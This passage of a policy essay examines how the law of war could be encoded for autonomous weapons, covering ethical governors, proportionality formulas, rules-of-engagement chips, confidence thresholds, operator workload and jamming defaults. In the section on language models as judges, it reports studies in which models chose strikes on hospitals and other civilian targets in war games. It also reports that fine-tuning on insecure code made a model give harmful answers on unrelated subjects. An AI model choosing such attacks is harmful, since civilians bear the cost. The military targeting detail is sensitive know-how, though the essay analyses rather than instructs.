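For the harm check, Arkin and colleagues used a table with five levels of target importance and four levels of collateral damage. The table permits no damage for a target at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Since high is the top damage level, the table never rules out an attack on the most important targets. They call these values purely hypothetical. A lawyer would object to level 5 in particular, since no target is important enough to make every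 amount of civilian harm lawful.

### What the simulations tested

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor on a simulated drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two guided bombs. They set the control software to attack every enemy it recognised, so any restraint had to come from the governor. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a kill zone. The governor blocks the attack because it classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor tries different weapon release positions until it finds one that spares both buildings, although the people in the taxi may die.

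The simulations showed that the logic reaches the intended result if the information it receives is correct. They did not test whether a drone would have recognised the soldiers, the hospital or the taxi. Arkin and colleagues state that accurate target recognition is a major assumption of their research. The weapons' damage radii and their effectiveness against a convoy (2 per cent for the gun, 20 for a Hellfire, 90 for a bomb) were also invented.

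A small inconsistency in the convoy scenario shows how much depends on numbers that people supply. Arkin and colleagues first give the targets a fairly low importance of 2, but later describe their importance as moderate. If moderate means 3, the table allows medium damage instead of low, and this difference could decide whether the passengers in the taxi count as acceptable losses.

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objected that the governor might act as a "choke" that blocks many legitimate attacks, since a war produces more situations than anyone can program for. He also objected that it cannot learn. The first objection, which matches the FCAS forum's worry about flexibility, is fair, because the governor rules out any attack that no obligation describes. The second is weaker. Musandu's own design includes a rule under which a weapon concludes from observation that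 a target is hostile and then attacks it. That would restore flexibility, but it would give up the governor's main advantage, which is that people can read beforehand what it will allow.

It is unclear whether the US military ever wanted such a system. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he had handed in the project and received little or no feedback, although the Defense Department kept talking to him.

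### A formula for excessive harm

The governor's table leaves open how to measure harm and importance. In 2022, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, a lawyer and two computer scientists, tried to be more exact in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. They followed a commander's work from setting goals through choosing targets and weapons to the attack and its assessment, and wrote three of the legal duties involved as formulas. In the formulas, IH stands for the incidental harm to civilians that an option would cause, and MA for its military advantage.

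- Choice of target: if two targets offer about the same advantage, attack the one with the smaller IH.
- Proportionality: an option is lawful only if IH / MA ≤ p, where p marks the point at which harm becomes excessive.
- Minimising harm: among the available options, choose the one with the lowest IH / MA.

Both quantities are expected values. If an attack has an 80 per cent chance of harming nobody and a 20 per cent chance of causing harm that scores 5, its IH is 0.2 × 5 = 1.

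Suppose a commander can attack an SA-22 beside a road in three ways, wants an advantage of at least 5, and uses p = 0.5. The scores are invented.

| Option | MA | IH | IH / MA | Proportionate? | Lowest ratio? | Meets the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb now | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Missile, once the traffic has passed | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gunfire at the radar antenna | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes | No |

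Most officers would choose the missile. But Kwik and colleagues' system checks every option against each test separately and keeps only those that pass them all. Only gunfire passes the test for minimising harm, but it doesn't meet the commander's goal, so the system proposes nothing. Engineers could fix this by removing options that miss the goal before they compare ratios. The error also supports using formulas, because it would have been much harder to find in prose.

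The scores themselves are a bigger problem. According to Kwik and colleagues, the inputs would come from these sources:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Goals, as minimum scores | The commander |
| Possible attacks | Software, from intelligence and the circumstances |
| Possible results and their probabilities | Prediction software |
| Scores for harm and advantage | People who label example results, and a model trained on their labels |
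| Treaty requirements | Explicit logical rules |
| The limit p | They do not say who sets it |

The value of p, the limit on the ratio of civilian harm to military advantage, has no meaning until someone decides how many points to assign to a dead civilian and a destroyed radar. If the labellers double every score for military advantage, all the ratios halve, and some attacks that counted as unlawful now count as lawful, although p has not changed. This moves the judgement about what is excessive from a commander who knows the road to people in an office, who may have labelled "vehicle destroyed, three civilians dead" years earlier.

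Kwik and colleagues want the legal tests to be explicit but would allow less transparent neural networks to supply the numbers. An investigator could then see that the system approved an attack because a harm value of 0.31 is less than 0.5, but might never learn why the value was 0.31. They did not build or test such a system, and they concede that some functions, such as telling fighters from civilians, may be very hard to implement. The formulas would therefore be most reliable where a weapon operates only among military objects, but Kwik and colleagues note that commanders can skip the tests for proportionality and minimising harm there.

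### Rules of engagement that run on a chip

More recently, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) proposed leaving the difficult judgements to people and concentrating on making the rest enforceable. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes their "Autonomy Under Law Architecture", which they designed mainly for AI agents that act for companies and public authorities, though one part concerns armed forces.

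Under the proposal, each autonomous system would first be entered in a register that ties it to a responsible organisation and officer. Lawyers and planners would then write the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan in two parallel versions, pairing each paragraph for human readers with a rule for the machine. Each rule would specify a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the machine must give. Before the system acts, a program called the "legal interlock" would check the proposed act against these rules and allow it, deny it or pass it to a named person. For some kinds of attack, several officers' interlocks would all have to allow the act.

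For the vehicle entry, the paragraph might read "Attack only SA-22s in area C, until 10:00", and the rule beside it might read "type = SA-22 AND position inside C AND time < 10:00". A computer can evaluate the rule in a fraction of a second, but it takes the vehicle's type as given, as Arkin's governor did.

Blycha and colleagues illustrate the idea with Operation ACME VIGIL, a fictional exercise in which a search-and-rescue drone flies over mountains. Before take-off, the drone receives four rules, which run on a dedicated chip and block any manoeuvre outside the plan, whether or not the radio link works. Two more rules run on the ground. If the link drops, the drone sends a record of every decision when it returns, and the ground system checks the record. If headquarters withdrew the mission's authority while the link was down, the drone stops acting under the plan as soon as it receives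 the message.

The example explains a design but does not show that it works. Nobody has flown the drone, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper. They accept that the commander and the legal officer must still judge distinction and proportionality, and that badly drafted rules can do more harm than they prevent. An officer could also approve a request without reading it, although the record would at least contain the officer's name.

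Compared with Arkin's governor, the proposal adds a record of who wrote and approved each rule, and a chip that applies the rules without a radio link. It does not make vague terms easier to code. It works better for the rules of engagement than for the commander's intent, which, like any order under mission command, relies on much that nobody writes down.

### Which parts a machine can check

Some conditions can go into code almost unchanged. A clock measures time, satellite navigation gives a position (unless the enemy jams or falsifies the signal), and a counter can limit a drone to one missile. Recognising a class of object is less certain, but testers can measure how often the software gets it wrong.

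No sensor measures hostile intent, surrender or excessive harm. Arkin and colleagues' program contains an instruction to treat targets that have surrendered or are wounded as non-combatants and to tell friendly forces to take them prisoner. The instruction takes up only a few lines of code, but it works only if another part of the robot has already noticed the surrender. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers surrendered to an American reconnaissance drone by waving white cloths at it, which worked because sailors were watching the pictures.

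Engineers can replace such a term with something measurable. The following substitutes are illustrative.

| Term | What software could check instead | A case in which this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent | The car keeps coming after two warnings | Its brakes have failed |
| Surrender | The crew has moved 50 metres away from its vehicle | A wounded gunner is still inside, waving a shirt |
| Excessive harm | More than two people are within 100 metres | A family is in a cellar, where the sensors cannot see it |

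A substitute may still be useful. "Do not fire if the crew has left the vehicle" would save some lives, and an error would leave an empty SA-22 intact. The substitute for hostile intent is more dangerous, because an error would kill the driver. Forces can therefore use rough substitutes more readily for reasons to hold fire than for reasons to shoot.

The steps by which armed forces choose their targets show where the judgement sits. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes selection in NATO as a series of filters that gradually narrow a pool of candidates. Suppose an enemy has 5,000 vehicles in a region:

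1. NATO's governing council permits attacks on air defences but not, for example, on the enemy's railways. This leaves 60 vehicles.
2. Intelligence staff find that the SA-22s matter most to the enemy and locate 12 of them, which go on a list of candidates.
3. Reviewers check the intelligence. They drop two vehicles because the only source is an informer whom they do not trust.
4. A formal validation asks whether each remaining vehicle is a lawful target and whether the ROE permit an attack. Two stand in the courtyard of a museum and go on a restricted list.
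5. Planners weigh the expected civilian harm and the weapons available. Six vehicles reach the final list in order of priority.
6. Before firing, a pilot has to confirm that the object in view really is the vehicle on the list.

Software already helps at every stage, but Sari points out that no existing system carries out the whole process. Checking the intelligence in step 3 is among the hardest parts to automate, because deciding whether to believe a source is a qualitative judgement that is hard to reduce to a formula.

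An autonomous weapon that searches a valley for SA-22s enters the targeting process near the end. People have approved the category of target, and the weapon finds a vehicle that fits it. But a vehicle that was not on a target list has not been through steps 3 to 5, so nobody has checked whether it is beside a museum, for example. Unless the planners settled that question for the whole valley in advance, the weapon has to check this itself or it goes unchecked.

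Lawyers disagree about how much the planners can settle in advance. According to Sari, the Red Cross suggests that before launching the weapon, an operator must complete the legal duty to verify the target. Sari considers this impossible when the weapon chooses among members of a category. He divides the duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and establishing which object it is. The duty concerns the particular object attacked, so nobody can finish these tasks until a person or machine has found it.

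If the Red Cross is right, forces can permit such attacks only where planners know in advance that everything matching the description is a lawful target, which limits the attacks to small areas and short periods. If Sari is right that the machine performs part of the verification, the catalogue has to specify how, for example by listing the sensors it must use.

Under either view, the type of target matters a great deal. An SA-22 is a military object by its nature, so lawyers can classify the type once and leave the machine to recognise it, except in special cases such as a captured vehicle in a museum. A civilian lorry becomes a lawful target only through its use, such as carrying ammunition to the front. A machine can easily recognise the lorry, but it cannot determine the load from that alone. Sari notes that most autonomous weapons have so far fired at missiles and military aircraft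 in places with few civilians. This may be a large part of why their simple rules sufficed.

### Language models as judges

Language models seem to avoid this problem because they can process the word "excessive" as written, so engineers do not have to reduce it to a distance and a head count. Researchers have begun to test what the models do when given such wording.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 simulate an air war between six invented countries. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a menu of 30. The menu ranged from diplomatic messages to strikes on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and purely civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. He ran 30 simulations with each model, ten in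 each of three regions.

All three models attacked civilian targets, in 5 to 20 of 30 simulations (16.7 to 66.7 per cent) depending on the model. Llama chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. Only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically reliable, and the region made no measurable difference. The models also became less careful as the war went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike a casualty score based on three comparable real events (5 for a bridge, 210 for a hospital), and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

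With six countries each taking up to three actions on each of 14 turns, a simulation contains up to 252 choices, so even Llama's strikes on civilians made up only about one or two in a hundred. The problem with relying on a model's judgment is that an action that is rare in any single answer becomes likely to occur at least once over a long operation.

The experiment has limits as evidence about catalogues. The models are old, and a player in a war game may choose differently from a system that advises a real headquarters. Drinkall also measured the choices against legal categories of target, not against a commander's rules of engagement. Most importantly, the menu included the hospital as an option. A catalogue would leave it out, which would rule out every strike that Drinkall counts as a clear breach. The railway station would remain, since it can be a lawful target when troops are using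 it, and someone would still have to judge whether they are using it that day.

*WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark with 136 military scenarios, includes newer models and scores how well their answers comply with the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 92.0 per cent, and Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a device in the field, scored 31.0 per cent. Large commercial models failed mostly in subtle cases, such as weighing several military aims against civilian harm, while small ones made basic mistakes. A model's readiness to refuse military requests poorly predicted how lawful its answers were when it did respond. This supports Drinkall's doubt about tests that give a model an unlawful order and count refusals.

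The gap between large and small models is a problem for weapons because a drone depends most on its onboard model when it has lost contact and cannot reach a large model in a data centre. Newer small models will presumably score higher, but any model that fits on a drone is likely to lag behind the best available.

In *WARBENCH*, 38 per cent of all violations involved disproportionate force. Attacks on protected sites (27 per cent) and the use of forbidden weapons (11 per cent) made up another 38 per cent, and the rest were indiscriminate attacks on civilians (19 per cent) and miscellaneous cases (5 per cent). Ordinary software could prevent many of the violations involving protected sites or forbidden weapons if it had a complete map of the sites and a list of permitted weapons. A specific catalogue could therefore prevent perhaps a third of all violations without any judgement by the model,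 but it would do little about disproportionate force, where even the best models still make mistakes.

### Training on principles, broad or detailed

Developers can train a model to follow written principles instead of checking it from outside. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic compared a single broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", with longer lists of specific ones. Their largest models learned a good deal of harmless behaviour from the broad principle alone, but the detailed lists gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

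Later work makes the choice between broad and specific rules less clear-cut. In December 2024, OpenAI reported on models that it had taught the text of its safety policies and trained to reason about the relevant passages before answering. They resisted more attempts to trick them and refused fewer harmless requests, so detailed rules did not have to make a model more rigid. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after further training on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, gave harmful answers to selected questions about quite different subjects about a fifth of the time. Training a model to obey one catalogue entry may therefore change its behaviour where that entry does not apply, and testers would have to check for this.

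The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies mainly on explained values and the model's judgement. It keeps firm rules for a few cases because errors may be so serious that behaviour has to be predictable, the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or people may try to manipulate the model. All three reasons apply to a decision to attack. However, none of this work tested weapons, and training makes a behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. A chip that blocks the release of a missile outside area C works the same way whatever the model has learned.

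### Entries that have to be specific

A machine can apply an entry by itself only if the entry is precise, but a precise entry can still be wide in scope. Examples are a ban on releasing weapons outside the area marked on the map, a list of forbidden weapons, a limit on the number of shots, and a rule that the machine may attack only types of object that are military by nature. A ministry can write these entries once, and Kaplow's argument about cost also favours doing so because they come up in almost every mission.

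A catalogue entry that replaces a human judgement with a number has to be written for a specific mission. No single number can define "excessive" civilian harm for both an empty valley and a motorway. A planner who has found out who lives in a valley and how important the target is can write "do not attack if there are more than two people within 100 metres" for that valley on a particular morning. The same limit may be wrong in the next valley, but the machine would still apply it exactly.

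Targets that are military only because of their use need the most specific entries. A permission to attack "lorries carrying ammunition" leaves the machine to decide whether a given lorry is carrying ammunition. An entry that a machine can apply would have to identify one lorry that people have watched being loaded, and give its position and the time after which the observation no longer counts.

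## What the machine does when the catalogue gives no clear answer

Even an entry that names a single lorry leaves the machine without an answer if two lorries of the same model are parked at the stated position. Participants in the FCAS Forum discussed such cases in October 2022, asking how a machine can "meaningfully hand over to humans in the rule of doubt" and what happens if communications fail. They raised communications again in March 2023, but the minutes record no answer from either meeting. Handover depends on communications because the machine must be able to reach someone.

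### How much doubt the law allows

The duty to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt comes from Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025) calls this approach "straightforward and protective". Article 52(3) similarly requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that the enemy is not using normally civilian objects, such as houses and schools, for military action.

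Article 52(3) covers doubt about whether a civilian lorry is carrying ammunition, but it doesn't quite fit a construction truck that resembles an SA-22, where the doubt is about what the vehicle is. According to *Out of the Loop* (2013), an article on autonomous weapons in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, the written law has no general presumption for objects, but an attack based on an unreasonable conclusion is still unlawful.

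The article also argues that a little doubt does not bar an attack. Attackers must hold fire if their doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate. A reasonable attacker considers the available information, the danger to friendly forces, the value of the target and the chance of another opportunity. A machine should therefore hold fire whenever such a person, given the same information, would.

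Engineers have to express this as a number, and a simple calculation shows why the number varies. Let p be the probability that the vehicle is an SA-22, V the benefit of destroying an SA-22, and C the harm of destroying a construction truck. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm only if p × V > (1 − p) × C, or

p > C / (C + V)

If planners consider the wrong strike 19 times as bad as letting an SA-22 escape, the threshold is 19/20, or 95 per cent. Letting the SA-22 escape is much worse if it is about to fire at a crewed aircraft, so the ratio might then fall to 4 and the threshold to 80 per cent. The law does not prescribe this formula, and nobody can measure the ratio. But the formula helps to explain why *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects a single threshold of certainty. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian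 Law* (2026) is more sceptical, and holds that judgements about who is a combatant or what is a military objective are hard to reduce entirely to a formula.

In *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, Koch (2022), the chief scientist of Fraunhofer FKIE, considers a threshold score below which a weapon cannot attack automatically. He warns that setting such a number might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. A threshold of 98 per cent would allow at most two errors in 100 attacks on average, if the scores are accurate. Koch also cites the terms soldiers use in reports: "possibly" (under 30 per cent), "likely" (30 to 90) and "probable" (over 90). These are too coarse for a weapon, since "probable" covers both nine errors in 100 and one in 1,000.

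*Out of the Loop* distinguishes thresholds that engineers fix during development from those that commanders can adjust. A commander may use a weapon with a fixed threshold only where that threshold is reasonable. An adjustable threshold, like the blank in a layered catalogue, can be stricter in a quiet area than in heavy fighting. Operators may also be able to raise it by radio when they learn that refugees have arrived.

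### Missing permission and missing information

The catalogue may give no answer because no entry fits the case. For example, a drone may recognise a BMP with 99 per cent confidence when the day's catalogue covers only SA-22s. The drone lacks permission, so a better camera would not help. Only someone with the authority to extend the catalogue can decide, probably a commander with a legal adviser. The decision can then cover every BMP the drone meets that day.

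In other cases an entry fits, but the machine cannot identify the object with enough confidence. It might give a vehicle under a tarpaulin a confidence score of 70 per cent when the entry requires 95. An operator can settle this with a second photograph or a radar reading, without authority to change the rules, but the answer applies only to that vehicle.

A useful handover to an operator has to state what is missing. An operator who receives only "vehicle, unresolved" doesn't know whether to look harder or call the commander. The message should also state how much time is left and what the machine will do if nobody replies. Without that last item, a busy operator's silence could count as consent.

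### Confident mistakes

Software abstains when it gives no label because its confidence is below a threshold. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) treats the confidence score as the first sign of an ambiguity that the software cannot resolve without a human. Raising the threshold reduces false labels, but the software then misses more real targets or refers them to a human.

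Abstention prevents only the mistakes that lower the score. Many recognisers calculate a raw score z for each class they know and convert the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

share of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a recogniser has classes only for the SA-22, the BMP and the T-72 tank, and gives a construction truck raw scores of 4, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 1 and 0.4, so the SA-22's share is 54.6 / 56, or about 98 per cent. This means only that the software matched the truck more closely to an SA-22 than to a BMP or a tank. Because it has no class for "something else", the truck passes a 95 per cent threshold as an SA-22.

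If engineers add a class for construction trucks and it scores 5, the share for the SA-22 drops to 27 per cent and the machine abstains. That solves the problem for these trucks but not for the next unfamiliar vehicle, such as a mobile crane. A machine can be extremely confident when it mislabels something unfamiliar. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but image recognisers labelled them as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence.

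Engineers can add a separate test for unfamiliar objects, but it also needs a threshold and will miss some of them. Requiring a second, independent sensor, as the narrow entry for 14 May does, is a better safeguard against misidentifying the construction truck. Planners can also keep the machine away from places with many vehicles of types missing from its training data. Both safeguards have to be in the catalogue before the mission, because a machine that misidentifies an object with high confidence will not signal that it needs help.

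### Ninety seconds per case

Reviewing doubtful cases takes people time, and narrower catalogue entries can quickly add to it. Suppose a group of drones makes 1,000 detections an hour, the software refers 6 per cent of them to an operator, and the operator needs 90 seconds for each. Those 60 cases take 90 minutes of work every hour. If a narrower catalogue leads the software to refer 12 per cent, the work doubles to 180 minutes.

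| | 6% referred | 12% referred |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per hour | 60 | 120 |
| Operator-minutes per hour | 90 | 180 |
| Operators needed if each is busy 75% of the time | 2 | 4 |
| Longest average time per case with only two operators | 120 seconds | 60 seconds |

Three operators could in theory do 180 minutes of work in an hour, but only without pauses. Cases also arrive in bursts, so a queue would build up that they could never clear. If the force has only two operators, they must either cut their time per case from 90 to 60 seconds or leave 40 cases an hour unanswered, which would add up to 240 after six hours.

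Tighter entries thus shift the burden of lost flexibility from the machine to the operators' attention. This burden is harder to notice there, because a ministry can count the permissions it has withdrawn, but the strain on operators may show only when they have to hurry.

Some referrals also come too late to be useful. While an SA-22 is getting ready for action, an operator has time to judge three cases in a row. But once the SA-22 has acquired an aircraft, it fires within seconds, so the catalogue has to specify beforehand what the aircraft's defences may do.

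Engineers can reduce the number of cases by treating a convoy of 20 similar vehicles as one case, or by applying a commander's decision to every later vehicle of the same type. They can also use software mainly to find reasons not to attack. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian targeting tool that identifies people and objects that forces may not attack, partly to reduce operators' workload. If Athena wrongly flags a tank as protected, the force loses a target. But operators may come to assume that anything without a flag is a lawful target, which would endanger any protected people or objects the software has missed.

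Fraunhofer FKIE's *NIMBUS*, a study for the Bundeswehr, addresses the same workload problem by looking for a single interface through which soldiers can operate several unmanned systems without being overloaded. In 2025 its researchers produced a demonstration workstation and a model for dividing roles between people and automation.

### How well people judge what the machine passes on

More operators would help only if they judged the cases well despite automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without it responded to 97 per cent of those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per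 cent of the time, although their instruments contradicted it.

*Meaningful Human Control and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, a critique of the FCAS project, cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey which found that neither training nor instructions to check the advice reliably prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. In 2024, Horowitz and Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course might therefore make operators more likely to rely on AI too much than either no training or extensive training would.

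Rice and Keller found in 2009 that people relied more on an automated aid when they had less time. That can improve results if the aid is more accurate than they are. But a recogniser refers a case to the operator because its confidence is low, so its suggestion should be trusted less than usual, and a hurried operator is more likely to accept it. Designers could withhold the suggestion until the operator has entered a judgement, which would add a few seconds per case.

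Real targets may also be rare among the referred cases, and people tend to miss rare things. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Operators may become worse at spotting the SA-22 if a narrow catalogue sends them mostly harmless lorries.

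Researchers have also tested ways of dividing moral decisions between people and machines. At the October meeting, the forum compared targeting with medical triage, where staff decide which patients to treat first. In 2021, Van der Waa and colleagues had simulated triage with too few resources for all the patients. Health professionals worked under time pressure with a software agent in three team designs that gave the agent different degrees of autonomy. They felt in control when they could quickly see the consequences of a decision, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences appeared much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task but afterwards called them useful.

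The triage result is a reason not to treat setting the machine's values beforehand as full control, because the consequences then appear long after the decision. It also suggests that an on-screen explanation achieves little if the operator has no time to read it. All these experiments used students, members of the public or medical staff, and trained weapon operators may do better. Still, none of the experiments supports the assumption that a person who receives a case will necessarily exercise judgement. Similarly, the US delegation to the UN talks said that an operator who only reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

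### What the FCAS demonstrator let people try

The forum has a demonstrator that could test such handovers. Airbus commissioned it from Fraunhofer FKIE and the company DMI Solutions, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*. The user plays the operator of a drone that flies ahead of the main force and looks for SA-22s. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021) sets the scenario near the Swiss town of Affoltern am Albis. The aim is to destroy an enemy power relay station protected by two SA-22 batteries. Two more batteries move in from the north and south, while convoys of other military vehicles distract the operator. The operator has to assess as many detections as possible before the enemy shoots down the drone.

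In *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator*, Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues (2023) describe the finished program. The recognition software marks vehicles in a video and labels each by type. The user can confirm the detection, reject it or mark it for investigation. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the software most. A second program, LIME, produces the heatmap by testing altered versions of the image and fitting a simple model to the changes in the result. LIME can observe only the inputs and outputs of the recognition software, which belongs to Airbus.

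One screen in the forum's slides shows a vehicle with the label "SA22 (83%)" and boxes around its radar and cannon. *Meaningful Human Control and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages* objects that the boxes don't explain how the software recognised a radar, or why the radar belongs to an SA-22 and not to another vehicle. It adds that the exact percentage may make the result seem more objective than it is. Users have to either trust the system blindly or check every detection thoroughly, which removes most of its speed advantage.

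This objection is a little too strong, since a heatmap can reveal some mistakes without explaining the whole program. If it highlights a shadow beside the truck, the user has good reason to reject the label. But it can also highlight a construction truck's superstructure just as it would a radar, and then it may make the user more confident in a wrong label.

Tests with the demonstrator could have measured how often this happens. Koch planned for users to find and identify vehicles with and without AI support. He also wanted them to be able to see which sensor had been decisive and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement. Osswald and colleagues describe a program that collects users' reactions, but they report no evaluation of speed, errors or overtrust. The video is synthetic, from an Airbus environment for training pilots, so even good results would be weak evidence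 of performance against real camouflage.

The forum discussed version 1.0 of the demonstrator in October 2022 and version 2.0 in March 2023. In *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, Koch and Grohs write that it is meant to show what ethically relevant requirements AI must meet and to make users familiar with it. They also proposed an extension for the combat cloud. To test handover, experimenters would only need to insert some wrong labels, vary the time limit, and count how many of the wrong labels users confirm. Until someone does this, the demonstrator is useful for discussion but doesn't show that people can control such a system.

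### When nobody answers

The machine cannot refer a decision to a human when the enemy jams the radio or a mountain blocks the signal. A catalogue whose default is "ask a human" therefore needs another default for when no human can answer. There are three main options.

| Response | What it requires | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Abort: break off the attack and land, circle or self-destruct | A safe place to land or crash | The target survives, and the force may lose the drone |
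| Return to base | Navigation that works despite jamming | The target survives, and the flight may reveal where the base is |
| Continue on a reduced catalogue | Planners who have assessed every permitted strike beforehand | Nobody can correct a mistake or pass on new information |

Aborting and returning are safest for civilians near the target, as long as the drone doesn't crash on them. But they also let the enemy defend itself with a jammer. If jamming ended six out of ten flights, a force would have to launch ten drones to complete four missions. A default of "continue and decide alone" would instead let the enemy's jamming remove human supervision from a weapon already in the air.

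A reduced catalogue can avoid both faults if it withdraws the riskiest permissions first. A reconnaissance drone can keep filming and deliver its pictures later without permission to attack. An armed drone might attack a vehicle that an operator selected before the link failed, but not look for another. The 2012 version of the American directive on autonomy in weapons, which *Out of the Loop* quotes, set the same limit for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications failed, they were not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

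For a weapon that chooses its own targets, the ICRC wants users to assess every possible strike before launch, taking into account any changes they can reasonably foresee while the weapon is active. They must also choose target types whose legal status is unlikely to change before the strike, which favours SA-22 air-defence systems over lorries.

Even a well-prepared permission to attack becomes less reliable with time. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a target area at random, two per hour on average. The chance that at least one has arrived since the operator last looked is 1 − exp(−2t), where t is the time in hours. That chance is about 1 per cent after 20 seconds, 28 per cent after ten minutes and 86 per cent after an hour. A reduced catalogue should therefore set an expiry time for each permission, and a shorter one beside a motorway than at sea. *Out of the Loop* also argues that relying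 on a weapon's parameters generally becomes less reasonable the longer ago someone last set them. Commanders who expect jamming should treat the launch as their last chance to decide.

### The last 500 metres in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers an example of a permission narrow enough to still apply when a drone loses its link to its pilot. Pilots steer small attack drones by watching live video from their cameras, and jamming often cuts the connection shortly before impact. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* notes that many drones that lose their link count as an instant loss, because most need a human to keep them airborne or on track. Manufacturers have responded with software that tracks a target and adjusts the drone's final course. Many drones in the war now have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones.

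In the version that fits a catalogue best, the operator chooses the target while the video still works, and the software only completes the approach. An entry might read: "After the operator has marked a vehicle, the drone may steer towards that vehicle for up to 500 metres and 20 seconds. If it loses sight of the vehicle, it must break off and may not choose another." At 90 kilometres per hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. With the traffic assumed above, the chance that another civilian vehicle arrives in that time is about 1 per cent.

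The entry covers one object and one function for a very short time. The operator has already applied the rule of doubt to the target, so the machine only has to follow the marked shape, not identify it as an SA-22. A jammer that cuts the link during the final approach no longer stops the attack.

Sources disagree on whether this makes the drone an autonomous weapon. The European Defence Agency says that AI turns a remote-controlled system into a fully autonomous one, while the ICRC says that locking on to a predefined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. The agency is considering how the drone flies after losing contact, and the ICRC is considering who selects the target. The ICRC's distinction is more useful for a catalogue, but it depends on the drone tracking the same vehicle. If smoke hides the marked truck and the software starts tracking a similar one behind it, the machine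 has in effect chosen a new target.

The entry also doesn't correct an operator's mistake. If the operator marks a construction truck, the drone will follow it. The drone won't detect a crew's surrender in the last seconds, and without a link nobody can call it off. The entry doesn't help if the drone loses contact before the operator has found a target. Some forces solve that problem by connecting the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the cable can snag or break.

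Jamming further from the target creates pressure to widen the permission. A unit that loses contact two kilometres out will want the software to take over there, for 80 seconds instead of 20. Trees and buildings hide the target more often over that distance, so developers will be tempted to let the drone search again, first for the same vehicle and then for any vehicle of the same type. The second permission would make the drone an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition too. Its catalogue would again need a list of target types, a confidence threshold and a rule for doubtful cases, all of which the operator's choice had made unnecessary.

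## What broad and narrow criteria did in weapons already used

Some of the settings that air-defence crews use have failed in combat. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The FCAS Forum nevertheless cited Patriot's 30 years of automation as free of significant issues, adding that humans perform the system's critical functions.

### An automatic mode from another war

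*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Patriot system came to work as it did. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. An operator can stop an engagement even in the automatic mode.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when its users would have accepted almost any risk of error. Patriot operates in the lower airspace, where friendly jets also fly and mistakes are much more likely.

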